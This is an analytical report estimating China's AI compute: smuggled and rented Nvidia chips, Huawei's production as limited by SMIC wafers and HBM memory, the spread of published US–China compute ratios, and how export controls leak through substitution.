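The estimate of diverted compute starts with public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost nine tenths of that compute. US prosecutors accuse people at the server maker Supermicro of diverting about $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, or about 141,000 H100e. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100e.

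Epoch AI first lowers this figure because most of the allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China. It applies a general discount of about 20 percent and uses a separate range for each large case. The range for Supermicro is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China. The range for Megaspeed starts at zero.

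Epoch AI then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption is that investigators and journalists have found 25 percent of the total. It draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent), reasoning that catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. The 90 percent range for the detected share runs from 10 percent to either 80 percent (in the main text) or 60 percent (in a note). The median estimate for diverted compute is 530,000 H100e, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

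A total of 530,000 H100e at a 25 percent detection rate implies that only about 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 H100e both existed as alleged and arrived. If that figure is held fixed, a detection rate of 50 percent would give a total of about 260,000, and a rate of 10 percent would give 1.3 million. No evidence about chips shows which rate is right.

The resale side multiplies the number of sellers in China by the volume each one sells. Epoch AI took much of this model from an estimate by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025). For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, or 118,000 chips in total. Epoch AI also assumes that 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the figure to about 144,000. That is close to the CNAS median of 140,000 for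 the same year, as expected from a shared method. For 2025, the model allows for much larger sellers during the months when the United States had banned the H20. Over both years, the resale side gives a median of 700,000 H100e, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI combines the two sides by averaging random draws from each, with more weight on diversion. This gives a median of 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows the interval and puts its lower end above that of either input. That is justified if the two sides independently measure the same quantity, but they share some evidence. Part of the resale model relies on Financial Times reporting that repeatedly mentions Supermicro, so both sides may count some of the same servers. A lower end nearer 200,000 is probably better for a forecaster who is unsure which side is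 right.

Epoch AI estimates 47 percent more H100e than Zakaria (660,000 versus 452,000 H100e) but only 23 percent more chips, mainly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s. Zakaria also treats the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e. The correct conversion is about 103,000 H100e, since about a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s.

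Customs records provide a partial check on these estimates. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases, the $3.2 billion difference would buy 180,000 to 210,000 H100e, or about 30 percent of Epoch AI's median. If most of the difference is AI servers, totals near the bottom of the interval are less plausible. Some of the difference could come from how the two countries classify or value goods.

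A newer allegation is larger than any case in the database. According to Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes*, The Information reported in November 2026 that a network linked to Megaspeed had moved about 240,000 Nvidia chips into China, in shipments worth at least $7.5 billion. Reuters could not verify this. ChinaTalk says the $7.5 billion is the value of the chips Megaspeed reportedly bought, which would include chips that stayed in Malaysia. If all 240,000 did reach China, the documented total would rise to around 400,000 H100e, but the estimate of all smuggling should not rise in proportion, because such a large discovery would also show that investigators find more than the model assumed. Zakaria made a simpler adjustment to his simulation when the Supermicro case became public. He raised the lower bound, and the median for 2025 went from 240,000 to 312,000.

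Estimates of smuggling in 2026 are only assumptions. One IFP projection assumed that smugglers would take 4 percent of planned US chip production, or 276,000 chips, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). This matches 4 percent of the 6.89 million B300-equivalents in Feith's figures, so the chips are counted in B300s and amount to about 630,000 H100e. Smuggling in 2026 alone would then nearly equal Epoch AI's estimate of all smuggling through 2025. Epoch AI does not say whether smuggling will rise or fall, since the authorities have recently disrupted several large operations.

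### Rented compute

In April, Zakaria's figures put rented chips at over a third of China's compute. In November, ChinaTalk used a new model and reduced the share to about a fifth. Its estimate for rented clusters rose from 1.03 million to about 1.2 million H100e, but its estimate for the rest of China's compute rose proportionally more. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, China can use about 6 million H100e, well above the institute's 4.6 million.

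The November article also puts rented compute at a third of China's total in clusters of more than 2,000 chips, which ChinaTalk considers large enough for frontier training. This implies that such clusters contain about 3.6 million H100e. The projected delay from a control depends on which share a forecaster uses. If a control ended all renting and the rest of China's compute doubled every year, the formula in the previous section would give a delay of 7 months for compute in large clusters but just under 4 months for compute as a whole.

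ChinaTalk has also changed its view of what rented chips can be used for. Zakaria wrote in April that delays in sending data between China and foreign data centres probably ruled out using the chips for large-scale training. A reader objected that such delays hardly matter for training and that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are the more likely obstacle. Later evidence favours the reader. A Carnegie Endowment (2026) study reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, who found signs of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, in six leading models from four Chinese labs. The labs could only have rented or smuggled these chips.

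According to ChinaTalk, three sites in Johor hold about 94 percent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at locations linked to Chinese tenants. Individual deals elsewhere are small by comparison. The Carnegie Endowment describes a $1.2 billion contract that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider. That is about 35,000 H100e, or 3 percent of the rented total.

The data from these sites also cast doubt on Zakaria's April figure of 1.03 million H100e. Tracked capacity in Johor and at an Oracle site on the Indonesian island of Batam grew by about 0.7 million H100e between January and October 2026. If the total in November was 1.2 million, only about half a million existed at the start of the year. The April figure may have included clusters that were still under construction, or the tracked sites may contain chips that serve other customers. If the April figure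 did include unfinished clusters, rented compute more than doubled in ten months, even though the published totals rose only from 1.03 million to 1.2 million.

In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, Cassia King (2026) gives a wider range. Her lower figure, 670,000 H100e, is the sum of rentals that journalists and companies have disclosed. For the upper figure, she starts with the roughly 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Removing chips in China and chips owned by companies without a cloud business leaves 16 million. Removing what US frontier labs use leaves 11 million, and adjusting for the remaining smaller owners leaves about 9 million that anyone could rent. She thinks the truth is probably near the lower figure if the reports are accurate. The upper figure is the capacity that was open to Chinese customers, and it would matter to a forecast only if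 they had the money and contracts to rent most of it.

Power figures provide another check. ChinaTalk puts the capacity that China's large cloud companies lease abroad at nearly 2 gigawatts today, and reports that SemiAnalysis predicted before the November rule that this would double to nearly 4 gigawatts by 2029. A data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. At that rate, 2 gigawatts could run about 1.4 million H100s, or a million B200s with the processing speed of 2.3 million H100s. Both H100 figures are above ChinaTalk's 1.2 million, but a company can lease power well before it installs chips.

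IFP expected renting to grow faster than any other part of China's supply. According to ServerNews, IFP projected that rented compute would rise from 1 million H100e in 2026 to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, while the rest of the supply would grow by about two thirds. The projection predates the November rule, so it is best read as a baseline. Some of the demand behind it came from ByteDance and Alibaba, which applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Those chips would have roughly doubled the rented pool. The Bureau of Industry and Security returned the applications without action, according to a House of Representatives disclosure that ChinaTalk cites.

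### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

All of these totals depend on a conversion based only on a chip's peak arithmetic speed. This is a reasonable first approximation for training, but it works badly for inference, the running of finished models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed.

The H20 shows how large the effect can be. It has about 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so the 1.5 million H20s that China bought count as 224,000 H100e. But it also has very fast memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100 for that purpose, China's total in April would have been 4.1 million H100e instead of 2.8 million. Worldwide, capacity for running AI agents is also growing faster than capacity for 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the first grew 4.6-fold in a year and the second 2.6-fold.

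The rated speed of Chinese chips may overstate their performance. Zakaria calls it an open question how well Huawei's chips and software perform in practice. If Huawei's Ascend chips deliver half their rated speed, his total falls by 350,000 H100e, or 12 percent. Chinese developers have so far avoided domestic chips for training. Expansión reports that only two of the 22 notable models developed only in China by 2025 used Chinese chips. An estimate of training compute should therefore give these chips less weight than an estimate of compute for running models.

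Chinese government figures are harder to interpret. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second) at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if these are 16-bit operations, as is usual in such statistics, but only 0.8 million if they are 8-bit. The higher figure is close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compares another official total with the Top500 list of supercomputers. The newspaper says that the two are not directly comparable, and Top500 is widely thought to be an underestimate, so the factor of 6,000 can't be used to estimate how many AI chips China has.

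Analysts also differ on when to start and stop counting a chip. Epoch AI generally counts chips when the maker delivers them, weeks or months before they run in a data centre. Zakaria does not subtract chips that have worn out. Even the figures for well-documented companies change. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and cut its world total by about 1 million H100e. This correction was 5 percent of the world's compute and equal to more than a third of Zakaria's figure for China.

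### Why published US leads range from 5 to over 20

The published ratios of American to Chinese compute differ far more than the underlying evidence does.

| US lead | What it compares |
|---|---|
| 5 | Performance of known AI supercomputers in each country |
| 6 | The world's compute outside China's reach against all that China can use, April 2026 |
| 7 | AI chips located in each country, sold since 2022 |
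| 16 | Compute for training |
| Over 20 | Compute that each country owns, projected for 2026 |
| 31 | Compute in 2026 with no exports to China and no smuggling |

The first ratio comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which gives the United States 75 percent of the total and China 15 percent. Just Security reports that a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 found almost the same split, 74 percent to 14 percent. In a later note, Federal Reserve staff (2026) warn that the Chinese data cover only verified systems and are a lower bound. The ratio of 6 uses Zakaria's total and a world stock of 20 million H100e. The ratio of 7 comes from Epoch AI, which used customs and production data to find that the United States has 72 percent of compute and China about 10 percent. The ratio above 20 comes from King, and the ratios of 16 and 31 come from IFP.

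Most of this spread can be reproduced with a single estimate of US compute by changing only what counts as Chinese compute. Worldwide sales through 2025 were 20 million H100e, and IFP's figure for US production in 2026 is about 16 million. If 72 percent of the total ends up in the United States, the US estimate is roughly 26 million H100e.

| China's compute | Millions of H100e | US lead |
|---|---|---|
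| Everything it can use (IFP, October) | 4.6 | 6 |
| Without rented chips | 3.6 | 7 |
| Without rented or smuggled chips | 2.7 | 10 |
| Owned compute, as King's figures imply | 1.25 | 21 |

King writes that renting a million H100e would increase China's compute by at least 80 percent. She must therefore assume that China owns no more than 1.25 million H100e, though she does not state this amount directly.

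IFP's ratio of 16 covers only training, so it does not fit this table. Sixteen times the institute's total of 4.6 million for China would be 74 million H100e, about twice what the world will have by the end of 2026. American companies must therefore use a larger share of their compute for training than Chinese companies do, or the institute must exclude many Chinese chips as unsuitable for training. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, without mentioning training.

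Comparisons of single sites also give large ratios. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest, which makes the American site about 14 times as big. The gap in yearly output is larger still, since the Institute for Progress expected American chip makers to produce 50 to 100 times as much as Chinese ones in 2026. Yearly output indicates how China's stock of compute may change, but it leaves out what China has already bought, smuggled or rented.

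A projection's starting ratio has to cover the same compute as its growth rate. King's ratio of over 20 leaves out rented and smuggled chips, so a forecaster who starts from it and then includes renting and smuggling in China's growth will greatly overestimate how long China needs to catch up. If the leader's compute doubles every year and the follower's doubles every eight months, the follower would close a sixfold gap in about five years and a twentyfold gap in almost nine.

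## Growth of chip production in China

Chinese chip production is the source of compute that US export controls limit least directly. The controls can stop a company from selling or renting out an H100, but they can slow a Chinese chip factory only by cutting off the machines and parts it buys abroad. Chinese production is also hard to forecast, because output in 2026 depends partly on a stockpile of foreign parts that is about to run out.

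### From wafers to computing power

Chip factories print many copies of a circuit, called dies, on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across, then cut up the wafer and discard the faulty dies. The share of dies that work is the yield. A packaging plant then mounts one or more logic dies, which do the arithmetic, beside several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the data. HBM has its own yield because each stack consists of memory dies bonded on top of one another.

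A finished chip needs both parts, so the scarcer one sets the limit:

output = min(usable logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip) × performance per chip.

If some packages fail, output falls by that share as well.

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI. Roughly 143 dies of that size fit on a wafer. Chinese factories make advanced chips with older lithography machines, and industry insiders put the yield at about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80, according to *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* in the Hindustan Times. At that yield, a wafer provides about 57 good dies, enough for 28 or 29 chips.

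Suppose that SMIC, China's leading chip foundry, makes 5,000 wafers a month for Huawei, enough logic for 1.7 million chips a year, and that Huawei can get 2 million HBM stacks a year. The 950DT, the version with HBM, needs four stacks and counts as about half an H100.

| Change | Logic for | Memory for | Output (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 million chips | 0.5 million chips | 250,000 |
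| Twice the wafers | 3.4 million | 0.5 million | 250,000 |
| Twice the HBM | 1.7 million | 1 million | 500,000 |
| Five times the HBM | 1.7 million | 2.5 million | 860,000 |

HBM limits chip production here until supply passes 6.9 million stacks, so doubling SMIC's wafers has no effect below that point. Beyond it, wafers become the limit and extra HBM no longer raises production. A tornado chart for the starting case would therefore show no effect from an increase in wafers, although wafers are the limit in the last row.

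### Memory

Epoch AI considers HBM the binding limit on Huawei's production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted HBM sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend on smuggling and on Chinese suppliers, mainly the memory maker CXMT.

CXMT's process is still at an early stage. In October 2026, The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* reported that only 20 to 30 percent of its HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70 percent at the market leader, SK Hynix. In tests, the product performed more like HBM3, the previous generation. Hindustan Times reported a similar yield, a fifth, for what it calls HBM3. The yield figures come from anonymous sources, but price increases also suggest a shortage. Huawei and three other Chinese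 designers raised AI chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. In November, Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* concluded that no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume.

A low yield also leaves plenty of room for growth. If CXMT reached SK Hynix's yield, it would get 3.5 times as many stacks from the same wafers. CXMT is expanding its HBM capacity too, from 30,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 in 2028, according to estimates that Epoch AI uses. Together, the higher yield and capacity would increase supply almost twelvefold in two years. If the yield rose only to 40 percent, the increase would be less than sevenfold.

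### Logic

Estimates of SMIC's capacity for advanced chips differ by more than a factor of two. A Nikkei report put China's total below 20,000 wafers a month in early 2026, while SemiAnalysis forecast 45,000 for SMIC alone by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Even the lower figure exceeds what Huawei needs for its newest chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI expects 1.07 million of them in 2026, which would take about 3,100 wafers a month at a 40 percent yield.

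Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter, though that figure also covers its lines for older chips. Memory could still be the bottleneck at Huawei. Phone processors and other AI chips compete for the same wafers, so a smaller designer may run short of logic chips before it runs short of memory.

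New wafer capacity also takes months to increase chip output. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a wafer into packaged Ascend chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at the Taiwanese foundry TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. At that speed, a line that opens after April 2027 would produce no packaged chips until 2028.

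### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's production from the memory available for each type of chip. The last column shows these production estimates multiplied by each chip's rated speed.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and previously smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 330,000 |
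| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Newly smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Epoch AI itself expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100e, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei's output would then be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of the confidence intervals. If CXMT and its smaller rival XMC supplied no usable HBM in 2026, the share would still be about 3.3 percent. Chinese HBM therefore hardly affects the estimate for 2026, but it largely determines Huawei's output once the foreign stacks are gone.

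The 950PR shows that Huawei can partly avoid the HBM limit. Its slower memory suits the stage of inference in which a model processes a prompt, but it limits speed when the model generates its answer.

Earlier forecasts were much lower. The Institute for Progress range in the previous section corresponds to 0.14 to 0.37 million H100e for Huawei in 2026. In another forecast from early 2026, China would acquire 320,000 B300-equivalents from all sources except renting, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 0.74 million H100e, with an interval of 0.35 to 1.4 million. Ascend chips made in Chinese factories were only a quarter of the central estimate, or about 0.18 million H100e.

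Epoch AI's median for Huawei alone is thus higher than that forecast's median for nearly all of China's new chips. Most of the difference could come from memory. The last two rows of the table, which cover new Chinese and newly smuggled HBM, add up to only 160,000 H100e. The other 700,000 or so come from the old stockpile, earlier smuggling and chips without HBM. An interval can easily be too narrow if its model includes only one source of memory.

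The higher figure also helps explain the jump between the April and October counts of China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80 percent of domestic AI compute production, so all Chinese designers together will add roughly 1.1 million H100e in 2026. New domestic chips could account for around 0.8 million of the 1.3 million increase in legal imports and Chinese chips, so differences in what the two counts included would explain less of the increase.

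### Performance per chip

Until recently, Chinese chips were catching up with Western ones in rated performance. In July 2025, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reported that the gap between the leading Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold, measured in 16-bit operations. The gap has since widened. Epoch AI puts it at about sevenfold in 2026 and 17.5-fold in 2027, but measures it in 4-bit operations, which the newest Nvidia chips handle especially fast.

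Huawei plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, the Ascend 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. SMIC's next process would make transistors only about 20 percent denser, so most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies per package. This uses more wafers per chip, but if memory is the bottleneck, Huawei has wafers to spare. So the worked example's result, that doubling the wafers changes nothing, holds only for a fixed chip design. If Huawei put twice as much logic beside the same four memory stacks, it could turn extra wafers into computing power, although the logic would be idle more often, waiting for data.

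Nvidia is also adding compute per unit of memory, and faster. Epoch AI splits the gap between the two companies into two factors, counting only the Huawei chips that Chinese HBM could support:

| Nvidia's advantage | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

Nvidia's advantage in HBM shrinks by a factor of almost seven, but its lead in total compute only halves. Its lead in memory bandwidth is 32-fold in 2028. Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support about 1 million H100e of Huawei output in 2028, little more than Huawei's total from all sources in 2026. Without more smuggled HBM or more chips with slower memory, Huawei's yearly output would hardly grow.

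Rated speed also overstates what Huawei's chips can do in training. DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Ascend chips, even though Huawei sent engineers to help, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

### Would a hundredfold increase be enough?

The best-known projection of this gap comes from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. McGuire's paper, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, compares Huawei and Nvidia from 2025 to 2027 under two sets of assumptions. The first is at the high end of public estimates, and the second is more aggressive, with twice as many Huawei chips.

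| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, median case | 0.4 million | 1 million | 2 million |
| Huawei chips, aggressive case | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| Nvidia chips | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's compute as a share of Nvidia's, aggressive case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the aggressive case, Huawei makes five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share falls by more than half because Nvidia's chips improve much faster. McGuire adds that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would be less than half of Nvidia's.

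The claim holds on his assumptions if the hundredfold increase starts from 2025 output of 800,000 chips, which would bring production to 80 million. Since 4 million Ascend 950s would provide 2 percent of Nvidia's compute, 80 million would provide 40 percent, or 30 to 50 percent because the 2 percent is rounded. Starting from the median case gives about 20 percent. Multiplying the aggressive forecast for 2027 by a hundred would instead give Huawei twice Nvidia's compute.

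Such an increase would be far harder in memory than in logic. At a 40 percent yield, 80 million Ascend 950s would need about 230,000 wafers a month, less than half the capacity China reportedly hopes to add by 2030. If all the chips used HBM, they would also need 320 million stacks, about 25 times what China stockpiled before the controls.

The aggressive case for 2025 was about right. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips that year, twice the highest estimate McGuire had found. His conclusion still holds despite that error, because Epoch AI's estimate of the 2026 share is close to his. But much of the 2025 output used foreign memory and dies from TSMC, so it is weak evidence of how many chips China could make from its own parts.

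China's compute can grow quickly even while Huawei's output falls as a share of Nvidia's. In the aggressive case, Huawei's yearly output rises from about 0.6 million to 2 million H100e in two years. The share helps estimate the US lead, but planning a pause requires the absolute figure, because a country outside the pause keeps accumulating chips regardless of what Nvidia does.

### The optimistic case

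China's targets are far higher than these forecasts. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a goal of 100,000 advanced wafers a month within one to two years, up from less than 20,000, and a further 500,000 by 2030. At current yields, 100,000 wafers a month could supply the logic for 34 million Ascend 950s a year, or about 17 million H100e. If memory production kept pace and only a quarter of the wafers went to AI chips, AI chip output would be nearly five times Huawei's 2026 output.

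Chinese companies have the money and the customers to expand. Tom's Hardware reports that the memory maker CXMT made a net profit of $19.6 billion in the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. CXMT runs three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and planned sites could raise its total monthly capacity above 600,000. A large factory in Shanghai should reach volume production in 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*, CXMT could also begin mass production of HBM3E in 2027, and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon are already testing it.

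Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. It is also adding two dedicated factories that could eventually exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines. Morgan Stanley thinks China's AI chip market could reach $67 billion by 2030. Industry observers quoted in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) expect much larger breakthroughs within three years as chip design, equipment, packaging and materials advance together. The article appeared in the state-run Global Times, but forecasters outside China did underestimate Huawei's output in 2025.

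Epoch AI also worked out an optimistic scenario for 2030. If Chinese factories process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100e that year. To reach that level from about 1 million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2028, output would have to double every six or seven months. Epoch AI treats the scenario as rough, and the scenario assumes more wafers than other high estimates, which put production at 1.4 million a month.

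The wafer targets are weaker evidence than CXMT's expansion because logic is probably not Huawei's main bottleneck. They are also hard to interpret because there is no agreed starting point. Reaching 100,000 wafers would be a fivefold increase from 20,000, but roughly a doubling from SemiAnalysis's figures for SMIC. Equipment is another obstacle. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* reports that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that SMIC had bought some key machines in advance but might not get them into production in 2026 because it lacked supporting equipment.

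If Huawei's yearly output doubled in both 2027 and 2028, it would reach 3.5 million H100e in 2028, about 3.5 times what Epoch AI expects Chinese HBM to support. Better yields, more smuggling, using slower memory, and putting more logic on each HBM stack could each close part of that gap.

### Market share and quantity

Market-share forecasts can make Chinese chip production appear to grow faster than it does. In December 2025, the research firm TrendForce expected Chinese companies to supply about 50 percent of China's high-end AI chips in 2026. It later raised that forecast to nearly 90 percent, compared with a 45 percent share in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*.

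TrendForce also expects domestic shipments to rise by about 83 percent. If the market in 2025 was 100 chips, 45 of them Chinese, then domestic companies would supply about 82 in 2026. If those are 90 percent of the market, the total is 91 or 92 chips. The Chinese share doubles, but total supply falls by 8 or 9 percent because the number of foreign chips drops from 55 to about 9.

The fall is larger if calculated from separate figures cited by Tom's Hardware, in which the market totaled 4 million AI chips in 2025 and Nvidia and AMD supplied 2.36 million of them. An 83 percent increase would raise the Chinese companies' output from 1.64 million chips to 3 million. If that were 90 percent of the market, the total would be about 3.3 million. The Chinese companies would have to more than double their output to keep the market at 4 million.

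China can gain compute even if it gets fewer chips, because many of the missing foreign chips are H20s, which have less than a third of an Ascend 950's arithmetic speed. But replacing H20s with Ascend 950s can reduce memory bandwidth, so a market-share forecast does not show whether China has gained or lost capacity for a particular use.

Domestic companies' market share also depends on which foreign chips Beijing allows into the country. The Swiss bank UBS expects their share to reach nearly 90 percent only in 2028, according to Hindustan Times. If China admitted the H200s that are reportedly in Hong Kong, the domestic share would fall, but the country would have more compute. A forecaster who treats a rising share as a sign of faster production would wrongly conclude that admitting the chips had slowed China's compute growth.

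### Controls on chips and controls on equipment

Chip controls reduce how much compute a country can add now, while equipment controls reduce how fast its own chip production can grow. In a hypothetical example of how their effects differ over time, a country has 5 million H100e, imports 1.5 million a year and makes 1 million in the first year. Without controls, its production doubles every year. A chip control stops all imports. An equipment control lets imports continue but limits production growth to 40 percent a year.

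| Years later | Stock without controls | With chip control | With equipment control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 million | 6 million (−20%) | 7.5 million (0%) |
| 2 | 11 million | 8 million (−27%) | 10.4 million (−5%) |
| 4 | 26 million | 20 million (−23%) | 18.1 million (−30%) |
| 6 | 77 million | 68 million (−12%) | 30.3 million (−61%) |

Equipment controls can have almost no effect on a projection for next year, but they can affect one for 2030 more than chip sales do. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) take effect on a timescale between the two. They cut off a part that every high-end AI chip needs, but China's stockpile delayed much of their effect for almost two years.

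Machines already in China also keep working. The most important are deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, which print circuits with light and come mostly from the Dutch company ASML. The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling China its more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines since 2019, and it restricted sales of the best DUV machines in 2023. Chinese companies still bought many DUV machines. One estimate in Hindustan Times is that they have at least 340, more than double the number at the end of 2023.

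The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would stop sales of most remaining DUV machines to China and restrict other tools. Allied governments would have eight months to adopt matching rules, after which the United States would apply its own rules to foreign companies. The Dutch government and the European Commission oppose the bill. An article in Hindustan Times argues that it would hurt Western toolmakers and the supply of ordinary chips while doing little to slow China, partly because it would encourage Chinese toolmakers.

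The bill was close to passing in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The package would also include the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales and remote access, and the Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November the Trump administration had commented on the bills but not endorsed them.

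An earlier version of the act would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that they would now need US permission instead. If officials refuse permission, machines will break down and chip output could fall within a few years. If they routinely grant it, the act will mainly limit new capacity. That limit would barely affect chip output before 2028, given the eight months of negotiation, the time needed to install machines and SMIC's eight-month production cycle.

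## How controls change foreign supply and investment

The comparison of chip and equipment controls above assumed that a chip control does not affect how fast the country's own factories grow. In practice, a shortage raises prices, and higher prices pay for supply that would not otherwise exist. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The eight chips would cost $216,000 at the $27,000 each that Chinese buyers reportedly agreed to pay, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Smugglers, foreign data-centre owners and Chinese chip designers can all compete for that margin.

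A forecaster who models a control can't simply remove a share of the follower's compute and keep its growth rate fixed.

### The leakage rate

Climate economists studied this problem first. When some countries put a price on carbon emissions, steel and cement production can move to countries that don't. The leakage rate compares the two changes:

leakage rate = rise in emissions outside the policy ÷ fall in emissions inside it.

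Carbon leakage is the rise in emissions elsewhere as a percentage of the emissions a climate policy cuts, with both measured against the path without the policy. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) collected 310 estimates from 25 modelling studies. Without a border charge on the carbon content of traded goods, the estimates ran from 2 to 41 percent and were typically between 5 and 25 percent. The mean was 14 percent, or 14 tonnes of added emissions elsewhere for every 100 tonnes the policy cuts.

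For compute, the leakage rate λ is the follower's extra compute from sources outside the control, divided by the compute that the control takes away. If a control removes a share s of the follower's compute, the net loss is s(1 − λ), and the compute delay becomes

D = −ln(1 − s(1 − λ)) ÷ g.

For a 40 percent cut and a baseline that doubles every year:

| Leakage rate | Net cut | Compute delay |
|---|---|---|
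| 0% | 40% | 8.8 months |
| 14% | 34% | 7.3 months |
| 50% | 20% | 3.9 months |
| 90% | 4% | 0.7 months |

The 14 percent from climate models is a poor default for compute. Carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, but a compute lead is relative, so it matters who uses the chips. If Brazilian companies buy more chips for their own use, the US lead over China stays the same. If a Chinese company moves a training run from Beijing to Malaysia, it has fully offset the control even though the world's total compute hasn't changed. A training cap is somewhat closer to the climate case, since growth in any country outside it can matter. But the danger still comes from the outside country with the most compute, while emissions add up across all countries.

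The motives also differ. A steelmaker relocates to save money, and modellers can estimate its response from past trade, but a government that wants to end its dependence on foreign chips may pay for factories that lose money for years.

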